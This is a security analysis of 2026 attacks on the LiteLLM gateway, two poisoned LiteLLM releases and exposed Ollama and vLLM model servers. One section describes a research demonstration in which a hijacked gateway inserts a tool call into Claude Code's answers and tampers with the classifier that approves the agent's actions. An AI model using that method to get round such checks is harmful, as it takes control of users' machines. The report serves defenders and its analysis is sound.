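Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* describes 2,721 requests that reached the company's decoy gateways from 21 addresses between 7 April and 1 June 2026. All but 17 used the connection test to try to make the gateway send out its own master key. Zenity reproduced the theft on LiteLLM version 1.82.0 and found that version 1.83.14 blocked it.

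The attack worked only on gateways with no master key or with the sample key sk-1234. Because the master key was either absent or already known to the attacker, the requests Zenity recorded would have gained little. But the same method could fetch any other secret in the gateway's environment, including provider keys. In September, Wiz estimated that nearly one in ten public installations still accepted the default key, according to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026).

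OSV's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026) describes another redirection flaw, which appeared in September and again let any logged-in user send a provider call to an address of their choosing. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* advises operators to run 1.84.0 or later, but 1.84.0 still has this flaw. Limiting which outside addresses the gateway can contact would guard against the whole class of flaws, including undiscovered variants.

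### From ordinary user to administrator

Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* explains how three weaknesses, each fairly limited alone, combine into an attack that the firm scores at 9.9 out of 10. The attack starts from LiteLLM's default user type, which can call models and create personal virtual keys.

A virtual key can include a list of functions it may call. Programmers added the list to restrict keys, but one part of the login check also treated it as permission, so a key could call any function on its list even if its owner could not. The gateway didn't check what users put on the list when they created a key, so an ordinary user could create one that could call every function in the gateway (CVE-2026-47101).

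That key could reach the function for updating user accounts. The function limited users to their own record but let them edit every field in it, including their role, so a user could become an administrator (CVE-2026-47102). An administrator of a single organisation within the gateway could do this without the key.

The last step was to run code. LiteLLM lets administrators write custom guardrails in Python, and it tried to keep that code from affecting the rest of the machine, but the code could escape (CVE-2026-40217). The security firm X41 D-Sec independently found a way out through the function for testing guardrails, while Obsidian found one through the functions that install them. LiteLLM later replaced its own restrictions with an established tool for restricting Python.

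Obsidian reported the flaws on 19 February. Five days later, LiteLLM merged a partial fix that stopped ordinary accounts from running code directly. Obsidian then heard nothing for about six weeks. The full fix came in version 1.83.14 on 25 April, 65 days after the report. Two of the three flaws had no CVE number until 20 May, when Obsidian asked VulnCheck to assign them. For the 25 days between the full fix and that request, operators had no CVE number to search for on those two flaws.

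Severity scores are a poor guide to flaws like these. CVE-2026-59821 appears to be the guardrail weakness that Obsidian found. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-59821* scores it 7.2 and notes that LiteLLM's own advisory gives 2.1. The two scores use different versions of the scoring system, which may explain some of the difference. Red Hat gave the higher score because a successful attacker controls the whole gateway process.

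LiteLLM's low score makes sense if only trusted administrators can install guardrails. But according to GitLab's summary, a gateway without a master key may treat every caller as an administrator, which would let anyone who can reach the gateway exploit the flaw. Operators deciding what to patch first should consider who can reach the flaw on their own installation and what an attacker would control afterwards.

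### The compromise that Microsoft investigated

In August 2026 Microsoft described a break-in at a LiteLLM gateway, one of three attacks on AI systems it had investigated. Microsoft's evidence shows in some detail what the intruders did on the machine, but the company had to infer how they got in.

The recorded activity began when the gateway process started commands unrelated to forwarding model requests. These commands searched the gateway's environment for values that looked like secrets and sent them to the attackers. Microsoft lists provider keys, the master key and the database address among the targets. The attackers then used the database address to copy the tables of models and virtual keys. They had already read the environment, where LiteLLM normally keeps the master and salt keys, so encryption would have been little obstacle.

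The intruders also prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency and removed the scheduled tasks of rival miners. They added their own login key to a service account so that they could return, and named their programs to resemble ordinary system services. Mining drives up processor use, which an operator may notice, so an intruder who skipped it could have kept the stolen access for longer.

Microsoft inferred the point of entry, assessing "with high confidence" that the attackers likely exploited the exposed gateway. It says the evidence is consistent with the combination of CVE-2026-42271 and Starlette's CVE-2026-48710. This judgement is well founded, but it does not establish which flaw they used. With a leaked virtual key, for example, they could have used CVE-2026-42271 without the login bypass. Microsoft also noticed that some of the attackers' code had features common in AI-generated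 programs, such as careful error handling, but it drew no conclusion about who or what wrote it.

### What a captured gateway can do beyond theft

A gateway handles prompts and answers in readable form, so whoever controls it can read and change them. This is especially dangerous with AI agents, such as coding assistants, because a model's answer to an agent can contain a tool call, a structured instruction to run a command, open a file or use some other tool. Software on the user's machine carries out these instructions, so if an attacker inserts a tool call into an answer, the agent may run it.

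In a demonstration, Obsidian's researchers took over a LiteLLM gateway and installed a callback, an extension that LiteLLM runs on every request. A developer using Claude Code through the gateway typed only "hello". The callback replaced the model's answer with a tool call that the researchers had chosen, which gave them remote control of the developer's computer.

Claude Code's safety check failed because it depended on the same gateway. The researchers ran the agent in auto mode, in which an automated classifier approves each action instead of the developer. The classifier's request also passed through LiteLLM, so the callback altered it to make the action look permitted. The callback then removed the inserted call from the next request, so the model did not see it. To guard against a compromised gateway, an agent would need a check that doesn't send its requests through that gateway, or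 a person who reviews each command before it runs.

Obsidian's attack does not require the model to misbehave, so better training would not prevent it. This distinguishes it from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document and hopes the model obeys them. Obsidian warns that cheap resellers of model access are in the same position as a compromised gateway and can change answers just as easily.

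Microsoft did not report altered answers in the break-in it investigated, and Obsidian's result is a research demonstration. But an altered answer would be harder to spot than a cryptocurrency miner. LiteLLM's admin page does not show callbacks set in the configuration file, so operators have to inspect the file and the installed code.

Upgrading LiteLLM does not stop an attacker who holds an administrator's key from taking control of the gateway's machine. Administrators can add tool servers that run as programs on that machine. LiteLLM limits which programs may start, but it allows general-purpose ones such as Python, which can run almost anything. Obsidian confirmed that an administrator could still get full control of the machine on version 1.88.0, which fixes all three flaws Obsidian reported. STAR Labs found a comment in LiteLLM's code that describes this as an "accepted residual risk"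 because the function requires administrator access.

LiteLLM's position has some merit, because an administrator already controls the gateway's keys and settings, and some organisations want to run tools on the same machine. But running code gives an administrator more access than the admin page does. It exposes every secret in the environment and any cloud permissions attached to the machine, and it allows hidden callbacks. Obsidian advises treating every administrator account as if it had direct access to the host. By that standard, anyone who knows the key sk-1234 can run code on the public gateways that still accept it.

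### Auditors, contestants and incomplete repairs

After the malicious release in March, LiteLLM hired the security firm Veria Labs to audit the gateway. Veria found CVE-2026-35030, a login flaw in which the gateway recognized returning users by only the first 20 characters of their login token. Tokens signed with the same method begin with the same characters, so an attacker could take over another user's session. LiteLLM rated the flaw critical, but it affects only gateways with an optional login method enabled. LiteLLM fixed it in version 1.83.0, and Veria continued the audit.

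LiteLLM also set up a bug bounty programme, which initially paid $1,500 to $3,000 for supply-chain compromises and $500 to $1,500 for ways to reach protected data without an account. Ten of the 14 flaws on GitLab's 2026 list, including Obsidian's chain from ordinary user to administrator, require an account, so they would have earned nothing under those terms. LiteLLM said it planned to expand the programme.

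STAR Labs describes four complete attacks on successive LiteLLM versions, which it developed while preparing for Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a contest that awards prizes for demonstrating attacks on widely used software. The first needed no key but worked only if the gateway had an optional setting that lets requests through when the database is unavailable. An attacker could then gain an administrator's rights by overloading the database. The organisers ruled the setting out but allowed contestants an ordinary user's key, so the later attacks started with that key.

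Between 14 April and 8 May, LiteLLM released new stable builds every four to nine days and kept closing the routes that STAR Labs had found. Each time, the researchers found another way in. In one case, they read a fix that restricted one field in a request for a new key and saw that it left a related field unchecked, which helped them become administrators.

In the fourth attack, a user could save a reference to the master key in the settings of a new virtual key, and the gateway later replaced the reference with the real key and sent it out. LiteLLM had blocked a nearly identical attack two weeks earlier, but only for references in model requests. LiteLLM had written a newer fix by the time of the contest, but the version the organisers used lacked it. STAR Labs had missed its chance to register but later showed that its attack worked on that version. An operator running a recent stable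 build may therefore still lack a fix that attackers can read in the public code.

The firm used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to search the code. Within minutes, the model found a way to overload the database, but the researchers still had to work out how to combine separate weaknesses into a complete attack. Models have improved since then, so this step has probably become easier.

### Private repairs and the users who wait

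After the malicious release in October 2026, LiteLLM announced a private registry for fixes to the most severe flaws. Organisations with access get the fixed software first, and LiteLLM publishes the patch and the advisory later. It argues that AI agents can quickly turn a public patch into an attack. Free users without access will run the vulnerable code for longer.

STAR Labs researchers found a new weakness by studying a patch, which supports LiteLLM's argument. Clark likewise concluded that the April attackers did not need a published exploit because the advisory and the open-source database layout were enough. A head start would help organisations that can upgrade within days.

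The timeline of CVE-2026-42208 supports this less strongly. The fixed version was public by 19 April, but Sysdig saw no attempt to exploit the flaw until 26 April, after it had entered the global advisory database. Sysdig could have missed earlier attacks, but the delay suggests that this attacker was following advisories rather than new code. LiteLLM could have used that week to urge everyone to upgrade.

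Keeping a flaw secret also works only until someone else finds it. Obsidian and X41 independently reported the weakness in guardrail code, and STAR Labs found an escape before another team published the same bug. AI tools make independent discovery more likely and patches easier to study. A private fix also reaches many outsiders, any of whom could leak it or compare it with the public version.

During the wait, free users can't know that they should disconnect their gateway from the internet or watch its logs. LiteLLM could reduce this risk by keeping the private period short and announcing in advance that a fix for a severe flaw is coming, without describing the flaw. The head start would not help operators who already ignore public releases. In October, Check Point was still urging users to install fixes that LiteLLM had released in the spring.

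## Two poisoned LiteLLM releases in 2026

Operators repair flaws like these by installing a newer version of LiteLLM, but twice in 2026 the newest version was malicious. On 24 March and 21 October, attackers published releases that stole credentials from the machines that installed them. Both were supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software the victims trust. The attackers got into LiteLLM by a different route each time, and the repairs LiteLLM made after the March attack did little to prevent the October one.

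### March: the compromised scanner

The March attack began with Trivy, a tool made by Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. Many projects run it automatically whenever they build a release. On 19 March a group that researchers call TeamPCP misused a service account to publish a malicious version of Trivy. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), the group also altered 75 of the 76 version tags on Trivy's add-on for GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. A tag is a movable label that points to one version of the code, so projects that used a familiar tag got the malicious version. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* found that this version contained the same credential-stealing code that later turned up in LiteLLM.

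LiteLLM ran the scanner Trivy in its build system, the automated servers that test and package its code. Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three mistakes that let a malicious version of Trivy lead to a malicious LiteLLM release. LiteLLM had not specified which version of Trivy to use, every build step shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and to the registries that distribute LiteLLM's container images. The malicious scanner could therefore read those credentials.

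Dholakia and Jaffer gave this explanation three days after the attack, while Google's Mandiant team was still helping to confirm it. LiteLLM's first notice had suggested that attackers took over a maintainer's PyPI account. The two explanations are compatible, because an upload made with a stolen publishing credential can look like one from a hijacked account. The Trivy link also has outside support, as BoostSecurity credits Wiz researcher Rami McCarthy with tracing the connection from LiteLLM's build system to Trivy.

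The credentials let the attackers skip LiteLLM's build system and upload packages straight to PyPI. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and 1.82.8 followed soon after. LiteLLM's public repository had no matching release, and LiteLLM later confirmed that its main code was clean.

The two versions differed in when the malware ran. In 1.82.7 it was in the code for the standalone gateway and ran when a program loaded that code, so an application that used only the library presumably did not trigger it. Version 1.82.8 also contained a path configuration file. Python reads such files at startup to locate installed packages, and it can execute code in them. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that the malware therefore ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that did not use LiteLLM.

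The malware collected environment variables, where gateways usually keep their main secrets, along with database passwords, cloud credentials and the keys administrators use to log in to other machines. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* adds that the malware looked for cryptocurrency wallets, tried to spread through Kubernetes clusters (groups of machines that run containers together) and installed a back door that checked for further programs to run. Upgrading LiteLLM would not have removed the back door.

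### The bug that exposed it

The malware in version 1.82.8 worked by starting a second Python process, which read the same configuration file and started a third, and so on until the computer ran out of memory. This is called a fork bomb, and Snyk concluded that the attackers had not intended it.

Callum McMahon of FutureSearch found the malware because his computer froze. According to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026), the package had crashed inside Cursor, a code editor. McMahon traced the crash to LiteLLM and published the finding, which spread through Reddit and Hacker News within the hour. Without the crash, users would have seen few signs that anything was wrong.

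Published estimates of how long the exposure lasted range from 40 minutes to three hours. LiteLLM says that PyPI quarantined the packages, which stops people from installing them, after about 40 minutes. PyPI had deleted them by 16:00 UTC. Estimates of two or three hours probably use a different end point, and LiteLLM's instructions may have added to the confusion. Dholakia and Jaffer told anyone who had installed LiteLLM between 10:39 and 16:00 to investigate, but the scripts they published for searching build logs covered only the period up to 12:44.

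The best estimate is that PyPI distributed the malware for forty minutes. An operator searching for infected machines is safer using the window ending at 16:00, because a company's own package cache can keep supplying a file after PyPI has withdrawn it.

The poisoned releases did not affect users of LiteLLM's official container image, because LiteLLM built it from a fixed list of package versions. Users of its hosted service and people who installed from the source code were also unaffected. The most exposed were people and automated systems that installed the newest version from PyPI, either directly or as a dependency of another package. This also put organisations at risk that run LiteLLM without having chosen it.

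### What the thieves took in March

LiteLLM released a clean version, 1.83.0, on 30 March, but most victims still had no way of learning that the malware had reached them. On 11 August the security firm CloudSEK estimated that the malware had affected more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 build pipelines. According to the software blog post *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies* (paddo, 2026), CloudSEK pieced this together from stolen data that the attackers had left in public.

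Hudson Rock, another security firm, reached a similar number. Its researchers analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce, Help Net Security reports. Both firms probably worked from the same stolen data, which would make the second count weaker confirmation of the first. A domain in the archive also doesn't prove that the malware ran inside that company. For example, a Samsung login could have been stolen from a supplier's computer.

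CloudSEK's pipeline figure of 434,000 is hard to attribute to LiteLLM alone, and it is not a count of machines that installed the malicious LiteLLM. ITPro put LiteLLM's downloads at more than 95 million a month, which is about 88,000 in 40 minutes or roughly 400,000 in three hours. CloudSEK's figure is almost five times the 40-minute estimate and also exceeds the three-hour one, and many of those downloads would have been of older, clean versions. The figure may be so high because a single infected server can hold the secrets of many pipelines, or because the data includes thefts from TeamPCP's wider campaign, which had also targeted the security scanners Trivy and KICS.

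The five-month delay matters more than the exact total, because a company that doesn't know the malware reached it has little reason to replace its keys. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) classifies the attack as an AI incident, although the same method would work against almost any popular package.

In May, attackers used the method elsewhere, publishing malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, including the official package of the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM was not affected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and has never installed that package.

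This gives some support to Jim Fan, a director of AI at Nvidia, who after the March attack recommended lean, custom software over long chains of other people's packages. An organisation that uses two model services could plausibly write its own small connector and avoid LiteLLM. But it would then have to build and maintain its own key checks, budgets and logs, and the login flaws in LiteLLM show how easily experienced programmers get those wrong.

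### October: the key that nobody revoked

On the day of the October attack, LiteLLM said it suspected that a recently patched flaw and access tokens (a type of credential) left in logs were involved. Two days later, LiteLLM (2026) corrected this account in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, explaining that the attack began with a key the company had published by accident.

On 27 May, LiteLLM staff added a configuration file to one of the company's public repositories. The file contained the master key to an installation of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool for AI agents that write code and submit it to GitHub for review. The staff soon noticed the mistake, replaced the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. LiteLLM's analysis links to the original version of the file, which suggests that people could still open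 it in October.

The key kept working for 136 days. On 10 October the attacker used it to enter the Agent Platform and took the GitHub token that the platform used to submit code. LiteLLM had given the platform the personal token of an owner of its GitHub organisation, with no limits on what the token could do, although a dedicated account with access to a few repositories would have been enough. The owner had obtained the token through GitHub's command-line tool after a two-factor login. GitHub doesn't require the second factor again when someone uses such a token, even for sensitive changes.

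The attacker now had an owner's control over every LiteLLM repository and spent part of the next 11 days collecting more credentials. They added code to internal repositories, which triggered build jobs that sent out any secrets the jobs could read. This gave them the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights and access to several internal systems, where they looked mainly for provider keys.

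The attacker next targeted the repository that controls LiteLLM's releases. They proposed a change that would make it fetch LiteLLM's code from somewhere else, but could not get it approved because LiteLLM strictly limited who could approve changes there. So they used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and made the change directly. The release system then took its code from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real one, BerriAI/litellm, which has no hyphen.

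The attacker still had to get the release approved. Normally, an authorised engineer starts a release, and a special account that works only on one device in LiteLLM's office approves it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to publish bug fixes more often, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. According to LiteLLM's early updates, a third account then deleted the build records, which left investigators with fewer logs.

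### The malicious version 1.107.0

LiteLLM's own system built and published version 1.107.0 on 21 October. This time the official container images contained the malware too, including those tagged "latest" and "main-stable", which many operators use to get the current version automatically. The times below are in UTC and combine LiteLLM's account with the more exact figures in TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026).

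| Source of the download | Malicious version available from | Withdrawn | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 11:39 | 13:23 | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| GitHub's image registry | 11:46 | 13:51 | 2 hours 5 minutes |
| Docker Hub | 11:46 | 14:20 | 2 hours 34 minutes |

Wiz puts the PyPI quarantine at 13:20, a difference too small to matter. The images stayed up longer because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to its Docker account. The release appeared at 4:40 a.m. in California, and the March attack had begun an hour earlier in the day.

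TecnoAndroid reports that several security firms detected the malware within six minutes. LiteLLM learned of it only shortly before 13:00, well over an hour after the release. The security firms' customers may have had some protection, but PyPI kept supplying the package to everyone else. Acting sooner on the firms' findings could have prevented most of the exposure.

Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of 1.107.0 from PyPI, according to The Vanguard USA. The count excludes container images and, like any download count, overstates the number of machines involved. At LiteLLM's usual rate of about 92 million downloads a month, all versions together would have had about 215,000 downloads in that time, so fewer than a quarter were of the malicious one. Most of the others presumably came from systems set to install an older version. If the proportion was similar in March, PyPI would have served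 about 20,000 malicious copies in 40 minutes.

### What the October malware looked for

The malware again ran whenever Python started. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) describes a program that steals cloud credentials, developers' secrets and AI provider keys. Help Net Security's report on Socket's findings also lists saved browser logins, browsing history and the login files of coding assistants such as Claude, Codex and Cursor. The malware had versions for Windows, macOS and Linux, so it targeted developers' laptops as well as servers.

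The malware also tried to copy provider credentials from LiteLLM's database. Encryption would have done little to stop a program running on the gateway's own machine. Socket's researchers warn that this code shows what the attackers wanted but doesn't prove that they obtained any particular gateway's credentials. Stolen Amazon credentials, at least, were in use within hours.

A second component checked a file on GitHub every hour for the address of more code to download and run. The file was empty when Socket looked on 21 October, but the attackers could have added an address later. Infected machines were therefore still at risk after PyPI withdrew the package.

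*LiteLLM: Gekaperte Pipeline verteilt Schadcode* (2026), from the German trade publication IT-Administrator, warns that using pip to list or remove packages could set off the malware again, because pip is itself a Python program. LiteLLM advised users to delete the malicious files without starting Python and, preferably, to rebuild the whole environment with version 1.106.2. It also warned that a machine could still be compromised even if none of the files were found. Anyone who had run 1.107.0 still had to replace every credential the malware could have reached.

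The poisoned releases did not affect customers on LiteLLM's private enterprise release. But the attacker had owner-level access to all of LiteLLM's repositories, so the private release may have been unaffected because the attacker chose the public one, which has far more users.

### Why the March repairs failed

After March, LiteLLM replaced its credentials, deleted about 6,000 old code branches and rebuilt its release system. The table compares the main weaknesses it addressed with what happened in October.

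| Weakness in March | LiteLLM's repair | What happened in October |
|---|---|---|
| The build fetched whatever version of Trivy was current | Fixed versions for the tools used in the build | The attacker did not need a compromised tool |
| Tests, scans and publishing shared one environment | Separate environments for each | The attacker changed the release process itself |
| The build system stored long-lived publishing credentials | PyPI issues a short-lived credential to an approved release process | The approved process published the malware, so PyPI accepted it |
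| Users could not confirm that LiteLLM had built an image | Signed container images | LiteLLM's system signed the malicious images |
| A stolen credential was enough to publish | Approval from an account tied to one office device | LiteLLM had relaxed the rule that week |

Most of these repairs were sound and would probably have stopped a repeat of the March attack. They protected the release system from outsiders who had stolen one of its credentials, but the October attacker had an owner's powers over the system and could change its rules. The token that gave those powers was in an experimental tool that had no part in releasing LiteLLM, so a review limited to the release system would have missed it.

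The attack might have succeeded even if the approval rule had not been relaxed. LiteLLM points out that an attacker with an owner's token could have removed the rule, and believes this one used two engineers' tokens to leave a less noticeable trail. That is probably right, since the attacker had already switched off the restrictions on the release repository. Nobody noticed that change in time, so removing the rule might have gone unnoticed too.

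Even so, the rule would have forced the attacker to make another suspicious change. It would have been much stronger if no single owner could remove it, for instance if PyPI or another outside service had required approval from the office device. Alerts that reached someone at night whenever an owner disabled a restriction would also have helped.

Revoking the master key in May would have blocked this route entirely. Limiting the platform's GitHub token would have kept the attacker out of the release repository, although they could still have used the token's remaining permissions. Both fixes were possible with existing security technology. LiteLLM had also announced an updated SOC 2 Type 2 report on 8 September, when the key had been public for more than three months. In such a report, an auditor assesses whether a company's security controls worked over a period. Auditors test samples,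 so a clean report can't rule out a single forgotten key.

### What a valid signature proves

LiteLLM has signed its container images since version 1.83.0, using the open-source tool cosign. Cosign computes a fingerprint of the image, a short value that changes if any part of the image changes, and signs it with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact image.

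A valid signature does not prove that the image is safe. LiteLLM planned the signing system in March to protect users from stolen registry credentials, files altered after publication, and tags that someone had moved to a different image. In all three cases the attacker lacks the signing key. In October the attacker didn't need the key, because LiteLLM's system signed whatever it built, and it had built the image from the lookalike repository. An operator who checked the signature on 1.107.0 would have got a valid result.

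Signatures would not necessarily have stopped the March attack either. The malicious files were Python packages, while the signatures LiteLLM introduced afterwards cover container images. If LiteLLM had kept a signing key in the same shared environment as its publishing credentials, the malicious scanner could have stolen the key too.

Comparing a release with its source code would have caught both attacks. In March the project's repository contained no matching release. In October, IT-Administrator reports, the official source for 1.107.0 was clean, and only the published files contained the malware. LiteLLM had already made this comparison for 20 Python packages and 20 container images after the March attack. Doing it automatically for each new release, on a system that the release process can't alter, would be a real improvement. The comparison is harder when a package includes compiled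 programs, because two untampered builds of the same code can produce different files unless the developer prevents this.

Checking the build record would have been simpler. Socket found that the records for the October image listed Berri-AI/litellm as the source. A program that compared this name with the expected one would have caught the extra hyphen, which a person could easily miss. An attacker with an owner's token could get around both checks by putting the malware in the real repository, but LiteLLM's engineers and outside users would have a better chance of seeing it there.

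### Changes since October

LiteLLM first locked its public registries, removed every member of its GitHub organisation except one trusted account, and assumed that the attacker had stolen all of the company's credentials. It then began revoking them, including those for outside services.

The company replaced its signing key on 23 October. GitHub did not show the change as verified until 30 October, when LiteLLM (2026) corrected this and published the new key's fingerprint. In the meantime, cautious users had reason to doubt that the new key was genuine. LiteLLM had earlier advised users to take its public key from one fixed point in the project's history, so that nobody could swap it unnoticed. Users who followed that advice would have seen the new signatures fail verification until they decided to trust the new key.

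Since version 1.111.0-dev.3, in mid-November, LiteLLM has used keyless signing, which avoids this problem because the build system no longer stores a signing key. For each release, the system gets a short-lived certificate that names the release process and the repository it ran in. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the December instructions, which tell users to check that the certificate names the release process on the main branch of LiteLLM's project-releaser repository, and that GitHub vouched for it.

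Keyless signing leaves no long-lived key to steal or replace, so it would help after a theft like the one in March. It would not have stopped the October attack, because the attacker altered the release repository itself. A certificate would presumably have named the correct repository and process, and the malicious image would have passed the new check as it did the old one.

On 30 October LiteLLM also published *What we are changing after October 21*, which covers why the March repairs failed and what the company has changed or promised to change. On 2 November it announced changes to its release schedule and a trial of a long-term support version, which normally receives fixes for an extended period without new features. The private registry for urgent fixes opened on 12 November, according to LiteLLM's blog. On 23 November LiteLLM said that Trail of Bits, a security firm, had helped to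 harden the software and that fixes were on the way.

The long-term version could matter most to ordinary operators, because it would let them take security fixes without installing every new release. It might also ease the pressure that led LiteLLM to relax its approval rule. The main line still moves quickly, though, going from 1.107.0 on 21 October to a development build of 1.114.0 on 4 December, or about one new version every six days.

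## Open model servers and the trade in stolen access

The attackers behind October's malicious release had to break into LiteLLM to collect keys, but many self-hosted models can be used without a key because their servers accept requests from anyone on the internet who finds them. Attackers use both open servers and stolen keys for LLMjacking, which means running AI models at another organisation's expense.

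### How a private server becomes public

Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, and it does not require a password. *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS (the research team of the security firm SentinelOne) and Censys (a company that indexes machines reachable from the internet), explains that changing one setting opens Ollama to other networks. A programmer may change the setting for a good reason, such as letting colleagues use a model on the office's one powerful computer. If that computer also has a public address and no firewall, strangers can use the model too.

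According to the security firm Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), Ollama instead listens on every network interface by default. The two accounts probably describe different installations. Ollama's official container image comes with the setting already changed, since nothing outside a container could reach a server that accepted only local connections. An operator who runs the image on a cloud machine and publishes its port can expose the model without changing the setting.

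vLLM, the server program for heavy use, is more open by default. Unless the operator names an address, it listens on every interface, and it checks for a key only if the operator has set one. Even then, the key protects only the functions that follow OpenAI's format. The operator has to block the other functions on the same port with something in front of the server.

Few vLLM servers turn up on the public internet. *Inside the Scanners Hunting Exposed AI Infrastructure* (CyberDesserts, 2026) suggests that companies usually put them behind a reverse proxy. This seems right, because someone who runs vLLM on several expensive processors is more likely to have a network team than someone who tries Ollama on a rented machine.

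Some operators may not know they have an open server. Exposed Ollama servers cluster at certain cloud companies. Censys noticed that several of these companies publish tutorials on installing Ollama, and that two other companies seemed to have set up servers for their customers.

### What the scans found

SentinelLABS and Censys scanned for Ollama servers over 293 days and logged 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries. Most hosts appeared intermittently, and 36% appeared only once. About 23,000 hosts (13%) appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for 76% of all observations. SentinelLABS considers this stable group the main risk because attackers can rely on the same servers staying available.

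Many of the hosts are outside company data centres. Under one classification, 56% were on networks that sell internet access, including home broadband. Under another, 32% were with the largest cloud companies and 32% were on telecom and home networks. Depending on the method, 16% to 19% had no usable label, so a security team that finds one of these servers often can't tell whom to warn.

Just over 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling. SentinelLABS rates exposed servers with this ability as the most serious risk in its data, but the percentage probably overstates the danger because Ollama's label means only that a model can write tool calls. Ollama returns the call to whoever sent the prompt, and the caller's own software runs it, so a stranger using a bare Ollama server is mostly limited to their own tools.

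The danger is real when an operator has built an application around the model, connected it to internal documents or systems, and left the application open too. A stranger could then ask it which passwords the documents mention. SentinelLABS saw signs of such setups, including chat models installed next to models for searching documents, but its scan can't show how many hosts are connected to documents or other systems.

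*From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, by Benjamin Marr of the security firm Intruder, describes a search of public security certificate records for addresses with names such as "ai" or "llm", which found about two million hosts. The team then sent "Hello" to the Ollama servers that listed a model, to test whether a stranger could use them. Of more than 5,200 servers, 1,652 (about 31%) answered without asking for a login.

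Judging by their replies, one server offered help with anxiety and sleep problems, and another was part of a company's cloud management system. Marr also counted 518 models that passed requests on to well-known paid models, including those of Anthropic and OpenAI, so the people running those servers were presumably paying for strangers' questions.

Marr sees a rising trend because Cisco found 18% of such servers open in September 2025. The comparison is weak because the two scans may have used different methods to find servers, and Marr's sample contains only hosts with revealing names.

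Open WebUI, a chat page for self-hosted models, has user accounts on by default. In Marr's scan, the team got into only 24 of more than 12,000 exposed Open WebUI servers without a login, or 0.2%, compared with 31% for Ollama. The difference in defaults is the obvious explanation.

### Why the counts range from 25,000 to 300,000

Besides SentinelLABS, three other sources have published counts. CyberDesserts, a security blog, compared Shodan and Censys results from a single day in May 2026. Cyera published a much higher figure that month. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) gives a lower figure.

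| Source | Date | Ollama servers | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | September 2025 | 21,100, reduced to 10,600 | Hosts visible on one day, before and after removing likely decoys |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days of scans | 175,108 | Every host seen at least once |
| Cyera | 5 May 2026 | About 300,000 | No method given |
| CyberDesserts | 11 May 2026 | 25,000 to 30,000 | Hosts found by comparing two indexes |

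The SentinelLABS figure is a running total, so a server that ran for an afternoon counts as much as one that ran all year. It can also count one computer several times, because internet providers often give home connections new addresses. The same data include 23,000 stable hosts, close to the number in the CyberDesserts snapshot, although the two groups may not be the same machines.

Honeypots also inflate the counts. These are fake servers that security researchers run to attract attackers and record what they do. Censys found that over 70% of the Ollama hosts on one of Amazon's networks offered 49 or more different services, while none at the hosting company Hetzner offered more than 26. A real model server has little reason to run dozens of unrelated services. When Censys excluded every host with more than 45 services, its total fell by half.

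More than a quarter of the Ollama servers that Censys found were not on the program's usual port, so a scan of that port alone would miss them. Moving a server to another port is poor protection against attackers, because about 80% of the requests looking for AI software at CyberDesserts' decoy arrived on ports other than Ollama's usual one.

Cyera's figure of 300,000 is about ten times the count that CyberDesserts made six days later. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) repeats Cyera's figure without adding evidence, and with no method given, it is unclear what was counted. The best estimate is that 25,000 to 30,000 Ollama servers were exposed at any one time in 2026, some of which may have been decoys.

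In the 2025 test, only 1,500 of the 10,600 hosts replied to at least one of two questions from Censys, although Censys suspected that timeouts explained some of the missing replies.

### Flaws in the servers themselves

A stranger who reaches an open server can also exploit flaws in its code. In May 2026 Cyera disclosed CVE-2026-7482, a memory leak in Ollama that an attacker can trigger without an account. Files in GGUF, a common format for models, state how much data each part contains, but Ollama did not check the stated size against the data it had received. If a file overstated the size, Ollama read past the end of the data into other parts of its memory and saved what it read in a new model file. An attacker could then use Ollama's own upload function to collect that file.

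The stolen memory could include other users' prompts and answers, the operator's system prompts, and environment variables containing API keys. The risk is greatest for a server shared by a whole company, especially if coding agents send source code through it. The Hacker News lists 0.17.1 as the first fixed version. Cyera advises anyone whose server was open to the internet to replace the keys that were in its memory.

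**Request forgery** is an attack in which a caller makes a server fetch an address that the caller can't reach directly. LMDeploy, an inference toolkit from Shanghai AI Laboratory, had this flaw in its image loader (CVE-2026-33626). It fetched any web address a caller supplied for an image, including addresses inside the operator's network.

The most valuable of these addresses belongs to the cloud metadata service, where a machine gets the temporary credentials for its role. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) points out that model servers often have broad roles because they need to load models and training data from storage. One successful request could therefore compromise much of a cloud account.

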